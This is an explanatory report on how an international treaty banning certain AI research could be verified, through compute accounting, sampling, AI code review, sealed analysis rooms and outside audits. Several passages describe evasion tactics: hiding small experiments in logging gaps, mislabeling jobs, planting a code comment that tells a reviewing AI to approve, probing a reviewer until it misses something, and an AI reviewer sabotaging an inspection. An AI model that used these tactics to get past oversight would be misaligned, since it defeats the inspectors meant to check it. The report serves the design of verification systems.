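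Suppose a company has 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month of 720 hours, they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and the company's logs cover 7.1 million. Repairs, crashed jobs and idle time could easily account for the missing 100,000, or 1.4 percent. A financial auditor might well treat a discrepancy of that size as immaterial.

If the company had secretly trained a model on 1,000 chips all month, it would have used 720,000 chip-hours, far more than the gap. But eight chips running all month use only 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.08 percent of the total, so the gap could hold seventeen such projects. Even if better logs accounted for 99.9 percent of the month's chip-hours, the remaining 7,200 would be enough for one.

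A great deal of AI research can be done with eight chips. Scher's estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 innovations used in pre-training the two models (pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training) and worked out from the original papers how much computing each had taken.

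The list includes the transformer, the design most large language models are based on. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the paper that introduced it took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single H100 running at half its peak speed could perform that many in about 22 hours.

The figure of one half is rough. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 13 of those 23 fall below the eight-chip limit. The five innovations that took the most operations all lack a hardware figure, so the true share may be lower. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and many later tests at larger scale. The hardware researchers use has also roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will involve about 1,000 H100s. But people doing prohibited research would have good reason to use less hardware. Even if the true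 share were a quarter, a company could do a lot of prohibited research with eight chips.

Instead of leaving this work in the gap, a dishonest company could log the eight chips as working on something harmless. Inspectors could then examine what ran during randomly chosen chip-hours. Each pick would have a 0.08 percent chance of landing on the prohibited work, so they would need about 3,750 picks for a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once. At fifteen minutes each, checking one month's records at one company would take six people a month. If reviewers would recognise the work only half the time, inspectors would need about 7,500 picks.

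Inspectors could do better by sampling jobs instead of chip-hours, because small experiments make up a larger share of the jobs than of the computing. If 100 of the month's 20,000 jobs were prohibited, checking about 600 jobs at random would give the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But a company that expected this could combine its prohibited experiments into one long job, so inspectors would have to sample both jobs and chip-hours.

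Accounting for computing therefore suits a limit on large training runs much better than a ban on research. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that a small share of the world's AI computing could fall within the margin of error. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, twice the number in Barnett's estimate. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly because smaller clusters are hard to find, though they suggest it might later have to fall to eight.

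### Catching the research when someone uses it

If inspectors can't find a small experiment, they may still be able to find its result. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at a larger scale. A new training method is also most useful for training large models. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored chips for relevant methods that nobody had declared. Tax officials do something similar when they can't see a cash sale but notice that a business owner is spending more than the declared income allows.

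This review could also hinder covert projects. Researchers who developed a method on a few hidden chips might want to train a model with it in a large declared data centre, where inspectors would see the code. The review would not help against a government with a secret data centre large enough for the training.

Where the reporting limit is set also matters. By Barnett's figures, for 24 of the 36 innovations, all the published experiments combined took fewer than 10²² operations. Under the draft treaty, companies could run experiments of that size without reporting them, even though the research itself would be illegal.

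With the approved list of methods, inspectors only have to check whether a method is on the list, which is easier than judging whether it is new and important. But a company would then need permission for harmless improvements too, and a dishonest one could hide a new method by scattering it through code that looks ordinary. Better training data can also make models more capable, so inspectors would have to confirm which data the company used. Scher says the methods for doing so need more research.

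### Who defines the format and sorts the records

The OECD could only recommend SAF-T, so countries changed it as they liked. A treaty could make one format binding. The technical body in the draft treaty would be the obvious choice to write that format, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions, and either might block a new data field that would reveal too much about its own companies.

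The format would also have to change quickly. Germany's proposed accounting format would take effect about three years after the rules become law. If an AI format took that long, it might describe methods that researchers no longer use. In an emergency, the draft treaty allows the head of the technical body to change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for up to 30 days. A similar power over the file format would be useful.

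An international division of the technical body would decide which kinds of research are prohibited, allowed under monitoring, or unrestricted. It would also answer researchers' questions about borderline cases. But somebody has to apply these categories to thousands of jobs a day, and usually only the company knows what each job is for.

If the company sorted its records first, as in Germany, it could leave a prohibited experiment out of the file. Under a rule like the American one, it would have to include the experiment but could label it a harmless job. Inspectors would check a sample of the jobs labeled harmless, and any false label they found would be evidence against the company.

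Scher also suggests that employees from different divisions, perhaps five or more, sign regular statements that the company is doing no prohibited research. This would cost little, but a company determined to cheat could probably find five employees loyal enough to sign false statements.

Military and intelligence data centres would be harder to cover. The draft treaty allows sensitive sites to rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. Governments would probably not sign without this exception, but these sites would be the obvious place for a government to cheat.

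### When no court stands above the state

The draft treaty requires each country to have an agency that can punish prohibited research. A company that withheld its records could therefore have to answer to its own government, much as a taxpayer does. Enforcement would be difficult if the government protected the company, perhaps because it had ordered the research, since no tax court could overrule the government.

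Under the draft, a country that suspects a violation would notify the accused country, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The treaty's executive council could then call for a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, call for sanctions or require the country to give up AI hardware.

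The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and it could order an inspection only if both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself. This is a serious gap because it makes the procedure weakest against the two countries that matter most. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although Scher notes that no country has ever requested one.

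The draft also allows a country with credible evidence to act alone. As a last resort, that country could sabotage another country's AI development with a cyberattack or bomb its data centres. This threat might deter a large secret project, but a rival would know that hardly any government would start a war over a missing log or 5,760 unexplained chip-hours.

Penalties should be lighter for less serious refusals. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define refusing to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that inspectors could presume the refusal hides a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. When evidence is ambiguous, they suggest first asking for clarification, then examining the suspect site more closely. If necessary, inspectors could read records that only software had examined before, or demand that the company switch off its chips during the investigation.

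Withholding approval for training runs may be the most practical penalty, because it does not need the council's consent. If a Chinese company failed to deliver its logs, the American inspector could refuse to approve its next run, and a Chinese inspector could do the same to an American company. Either side could abuse this power to delay a rival's harmless work, so inspectors should have to say which record is missing and approve the run once they receive it. This penalty would also have little effect on a company that only wanted to run small experiments, since those need no approval.

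## Running inspectors' software inside an AI company

People who design AI agreements have proposed three ways to examine the records an AI company hands over or the systems it opens. Inspectors could read almost everything themselves, an AI system could read the code and report only possible violations, or computers in a sealed room could check samples and release short verdicts.

| | Whole-lab inspection | AI-assisted code review | Sealed analysis |
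|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | Company's systems, with AI helping to search | Probably the company's systems | Each side's own computers, in a sealed room at the data centre |
| What each side has to trust | The company trusts the inspectors, who trust its records | Both trust the reviewing AI | Each trusts its own computers and some simple shared parts |
| What leaves the company | Whatever inspectors note or remember | Findings about compliance | Fingerprints of data, and verdicts |
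| Closest tax or audit practice | Germany's direct access | Embedded audit module | Repeating an analysis on a separate machine |

### Letting inspectors see almost everything

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records, and could question employees and examine the hardware. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security does.

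The main advantage of running inspectors' software inside an AI company is that it needs no new technology. According to the commentary, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could start with the largest computing jobs and ask the people responsible what each was for. They could also enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work without supervision.

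No team of people could read all this material, so AI would help to search it. AI Frontiers suggests using either the company's own AI agents or outside ones that the inspectors trust. Using the company's agents would be much like Germany's indirect access, in which the company runs the analysis and learns what officials suspect. The company could also secretly instruct its agents to skip a project, and the list they returned would still look complete. Using an outside AI would require either running the inspectors' software on the company's systems or moving the company's data off them.

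The rest of the proposal is closest to Germany's direct access, which gives officials a read-only login. But those officials may see only records that the law requires the company to keep. It would be hard to set a similar limit for AI research, because someone could describe a prohibited idea in any chat message.

Inspectors would therefore learn many secrets. AI Frontiers accepts this but argues that little would change, because rival states can steal the secrets anyway. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. A government can bribe or threaten an employee, or break in through networking software or tampered hardware.

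This argument seems strongest for ideas that hundreds of employees already know. It is weaker for complete code, data and experimental results. A spy can copy only what one insider or one break-in can reach, and may get caught. An inspector could search every project, including the failed experiments, ask researchers to explain the results and come back for updates. The inspector would also learn how the company protects its systems, which could help hackers working for the inspector's government.

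Other researchers have designed their systems on the assumption that giving inspectors access makes a company's secrets less secure. Baker and colleagues regard model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and algorithms as a company's core property, and look for ways to check them without showing them to inspectors. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, wants inspections to leave a data centre as secure as it was before. A company cannot take back a secret once someone has copied it. A ban on using stolen methods might stop a rival country's declared companies from using them openly, but not its covert projects.

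AI Frontiers points to the Soviet and American inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe how, in the same period, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. An inspector can watch trucks without learning how to build a missile, but usually has to understand a training method to judge it.

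It would also be hard to find enough inspectors who could read the material themselves. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would have to pay far more than existing inspectorates do or leave most of the reading to software.

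### Having an AI read the code

Scher proposes that an AI system screen all research and production code at declared companies. It might report that a file contains a new training algorithm without revealing the algorithm. Companies already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws in code, and Scher thinks some of these could be adapted to look for violations. Scher puts this proposal first in a list of ways to monitor declared companies, ordered roughly by priority.

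One of Scher's two doubts about having an AI review a company's code is whether inspectors can know that the right review takes place every time. If the AI reviews code when an employee adds it to the company's shared collection, a researcher could keep a prohibited program in a personal folder and run it from there. The company could make its scheduling software refuse any job whose code the AI has not approved, but the company controls that software too. Embedded audit modules have the same weakness.

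The other doubt is whether the AI would do the job well. It might lack the skill, try to sabotage the inspection, or be tricked. For example, a researcher could tell the AI to approve the code by writing a comment in it.

A company with its own copy of the reviewing AI could also test rewritten versions of a prohibited method until one passes. If the AI misses 5 percent of such versions, a company trying them at random will need about 20 attempts on average. Inspectors could prevent this by keeping the AI secret, but the company would then have to let a program it cannot examine read all its code. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some of the technical details so that both sides can check them, and keeping others confidential. The company would still have to trust the secret part, though it could limit what that part can send out.

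AI treaty rules are harder to apply than an auditor's. An embedded module can copy every sale of $50,000 or more without any judgment, because the amount is in the record. Even experts often debate whether a training method is new or would make AI more capable. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that some past arms inspections did not need such judgment. Sarin, for example, has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI also changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their tests.

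The draft treaty's list of approved methods would make the AI's task easier. Letting the AI answer "unsure" would also help. Cankaya describes a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and returns "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". People would then have to look at the unsure cases. If a company made 5,000 changes to its code in a week and the AI returned "unsure" for 2 percent, people would have to look at 100 pieces of possibly secret code.

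### One request through a sealed analysis

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a working draft of a design meant to keep all the confidential data inside the company's building. Several parts of the design do not exist yet.

Suppose an agreement allows a company to run a certain model for customers but forbids using it for AI research. One of the company's AI agents asks the model for a faster way to train language models. An inspection could proceed like this:

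1. The request travels along an optical fibre to a group of a few hundred AI chips, and the reply comes back the same way. The inspectors have installed a network tap, a device that receives a copy of everything on the cable. The tap calculates fingerprints of the traffic in slices, without interpreting what is in them.
2. The tap sends the signed fingerprints to the inspectors. The company receives the same signal and recalculates the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
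3. The company keeps the original traffic and a list of what it claims each slice contains. It lists this one as a customer-service chat.
4. Weeks later, the inspectors happen to pick this fingerprint for a random check.
5. The company puts the request, the reply, the model and the details of how the chips ran it into a sealed room in its data centre.
6. The room holds at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the company, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each checks that the data match the fingerprint, then reruns the model to see whether it produces the same reply.
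7. The replies match, so the company did use the approved model. But the screening software finds that the conversation is about training methods.
8. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the room releases a message that points to the fingerprint of the suspicious data but contains none of the text.

If the company had lost the data or supplied data that did not match the fingerprint, it would have failed the check immediately. If the rerun had produced a different reply, the inspectors would have had to find out whether the company had lied or something had broken.

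The inspectors' code runs on their own computers, which stand in the company's building and connect to the outside only through links that both sides watch. As in Portuguese tax audits, the company commits to a record before inspectors can read it. A second computer checks the result, as when a tax official reruns a company's script on the authority's machine.

The three sets of computers are necessary because neither side can be sure of the other's chips. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip without adding any circuits, by altering the small amounts of other elements in its silicon. The change was almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

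Both sides therefore need to trust only parts without electronics, such as a splitter made of two glass fibres fused together, which they can examine under a microscope. The company also passes each outgoing message through a relay that turns the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything the inspectors' device might have hidden in the light itself. The inspectors get a copy of the relayed message so they can check that the company did not alter it.

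Reruns need fast AI chips, which are too complicated to secure in this way. Cankaya proposes having a simple, trusted computer send the fast chips the request but not the reply that the company claims to have got, so that a rigged chip cannot just copy that reply.

### When the host is a hostile state

A tax official can usually find an outside witness, such as the company's bank. In the worst case Cankaya assumes, a government and all its country's companies cheat together, so the cloud provider, the electricity supplier and the chip manufacturer could all give the same false account. The government could also build a copy of the sealed room and practise attacks on it until one worked reliably.

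Cankaya's partial answer is that a government that wants to keep its cheating secret is easier to deter than one that attacks openly. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a violation is worth €1 billion to a government and getting caught would cost it €5 billion, any chance of detection above 20 percent should deter it.

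But this works only if detection leads to punishment. If the government expects to explain away three out of four alarms as technical faults, the chance of an alarm has to exceed 80 percent to deter it. Cankaya recognises this problem, but also that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every software bug as a violation.

The company could use the sealed room to create this kind of doubt. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers' results match, so if the company's computer detected the forbidden request, the company could make it return a different result. The mismatch would trigger an investigation, so the company could not block the inspection quietly, but it could turn a clear violation into an argument about faulty equipment. The inspectors could then check which of the two conflicting results matched the one from the third party's computer.

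The computers could also reach different results without anyone cheating if each used a different AI to judge the conversation. Both sides could agree to use the same screening software, but the company could then practise getting past it. Estonia's tax board had a similar objection to the encrypted invoice system.

If the company has to keep the original traffic, inspectors can recheck old fingerprints later with better software. Even a company that has practised evading the current software would then have to fool programs that nobody has written yet. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data for a month would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing them. But the data may include customers' medical records or government secrets, and Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might keep them for only a few days to reduce the risk of leaks. That would remove most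 of the benefit of rechecking.

### Whether a computation can be repeated exactly

The sealed analysis depends on getting the same result twice, which is hard because computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. An AI chip does billions of such additions, often in whatever order is fastest.

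The objection to exact reruns is that the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the company's own programs and the system that feeds in data would all have to behave identically each time. One unpredictable component would be enough to prevent a match, and every software update could cause a new mismatch. This burden would fall on honest companies as well as cheats, and would give both a reason to move their serious work to chips without monitors.

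Cankaya thinks the burden is much smaller. In this view, a company mainly has to avoid calculations whose order depends on which chip finishes first, and record details such as the chip type, the software versions and how it divided the work between chips. When a company runs a finished model, the only detail that changes from moment to moment is a single number, the number of requests processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reruns with a small language model. As another solution, Baker and colleagues suggest using whole numbers, because adding them in a different order does not change the result.

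The objection therefore looks manageable for finished models, but it is more serious for training. Chips in a training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so inspectors would have to monitor those internal links or treat the entire cluster as one unit. Each training step also depends on the ones before it, so inspectors would need saved copies of the model to start a rerun partway through. These difficulties seriously limit the design's use in enforcing a research ban, because many prohibited experiments would be small training runs. The design would be better at catching AI agents that plan such experiments than at checking the experiments themselves.

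Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. They let a company prove that it ran a certain model on certain data without revealing either. According to Cankaya, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on a single AI chip to prove that a mid-sized model had processed 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). At that speed, 3,000 checks a day would occupy about 28 chips full-time, which a large company could easily afford, though the most advanced models would take longer. The method still has trouble reproducing the exact rounding of AI chips. Inspectors would also need a separate proof for the screening, because proving that the company ran the model it declared does not show whether the conversation broke the rules.

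### How much an answer gives away

A yes-or-no answer about compliance leaks the least because it contains only one bit of information. A model's weights may take up terabytes, so inspectors could not smuggle them out in a few such answers. But Baker and colleagues warn that an output of only a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or a little of the training data. Someone could describe a new training method in one page of text, which takes up about three kilobytes.

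| What leaves | Approximate size | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Compliant" or "not compliant" | 1 bit | Whether the company broke the rule |
| A page explaining the verdict | 3 kilobytes | A training method |
| A complete copy of a large model | Terabytes | The model itself |

Inspectors who can choose their questions could learn secrets even from yes-or-no answers. Twenty answers are enough to pick out one possibility among about a million, so an inspector could work out a secret setting by repeatedly asking whether it is above some number. With 10,000 answers a day, a hostile inspector could in principle extract more than a kilobyte of information daily.

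The company can protect itself by agreeing on the tests beforehand. It can then also predict most of the results and check that nothing else leaves. In Cankaya's design, the room releases a verdict only if the company's own computer reaches the same one, so the inspectors cannot use false verdicts to encode a secret. They could still leak one bit each time they made their computer fail on purpose. The two sides would therefore agree on how many failures to tolerate before the company could demand an investigation of the inspectors' equipment.

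Baker and colleagues compare three ways to run tests at an AI company. Tests written in advance reveal the least information but require a great deal of foresight, because they miss whatever their writers did not anticipate. Human auditors can follow up on surprises, but they have to see some of the results and will remember them. AI auditors can also follow up, and the company can have their memory wiped afterwards, though it is uncertain how reliable they would be. If they prove reliable enough, wiping their memory would stop them from retaining what they saw, which German deletion rules and American secrecy agreements cannot do for human auditors.

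### What happens when the answer is unclear

Thousands of checks a day would routinely produce unclear results. If the screening software wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless conversations, 3,000 daily checks would produce about 90 false alarms a month at each data centre, too many for inspectors to ask to read the company's code each time.

Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous evidence in steps that become more intrusive only if the doubt persists. The first requests for an explanation could go through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, an arrangement that studies of arms control have found helpful. In the example, the inquiry into the forbidden request might end there if the company admitted that an AI agent had broken its instructions and showed that nobody had used the reply.

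If the company's explanation is unconvincing, the inspectors check the same chips more often. These checks take up the company's time, which gives it a reason to keep good records. The inspectors can then ask the software for longer answers, for example about which part of a program looks suspicious. If people have to read the material, the company's own employees read it first, since they may already know the secrets. The inspectors see the code only if this doesn't settle the matter.

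Baker and colleagues would also allow partial penalties for unclear cases, so that a government could not build up a large violation from many small ones it could plausibly deny.

The IRS also starts by asking for an explanation and becomes stricter later. But an IRS official gains nothing personally from a company's ledger, whereas a treaty inspector's government might badly want the code that is revealed at the last step. It could keep calling explanations unconvincing until it reached that step. The agreement should therefore specify what evidence justifies each step, and perhaps require the third party's consent before an inspector reads any code.

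### What outside auditors can see today

AI companies have some experience with outside examiners, who mostly test particular models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers hire specialists to test for dangerous abilities such as hacking, but that there is little evidence that anyone checks how a whole company manages its risks.

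The UK AI Security Institute piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined, in one of the few practical trials of anything like a sealed analysis. The pilot used Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips that lets two parties combine encrypted data in a program both have examined. Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break the current versions. That risk may be acceptable between a company and a friendly government, but it would not be between rival states.

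Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose much broader audits by independent firms. Auditors would interview staff and examine the inside of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and minutes or other records of its decisions. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict secrecy agreement, or an AI could summarise it for them. Auditors would also have to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, in either direction.

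The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not feasible yet. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and treaty inspectors would need something close to that because they have to assume that some hosts will lie.

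Many developers have committed to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires them to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks and to report the results to the board. The code lets the company decide who does the assessment, according to Gomez and colleagues. An internal auditor is less likely to leak secrets than an outsider but is also less independent, so a foreign government would have little reason to rely on one.

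American companies are about to bring in more outsiders. In September 2026, six firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is not binding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

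A promise that auditors will "monitor model safety" could mean that they read the company's own test results, run new tests on its models, or search its code and experiment logs. An auditor who sees only the company's test results would know roughly as much as Equity Funding's auditors did when they received a list of loans that the company had printed for them. If the contracts allow more, they could provide the first real evidence of how an AI company and an outside inspector divide up access, software and secrets. But the companies choose these auditors, so the contracts would not show how the same terms work with an inspector from a rival country.
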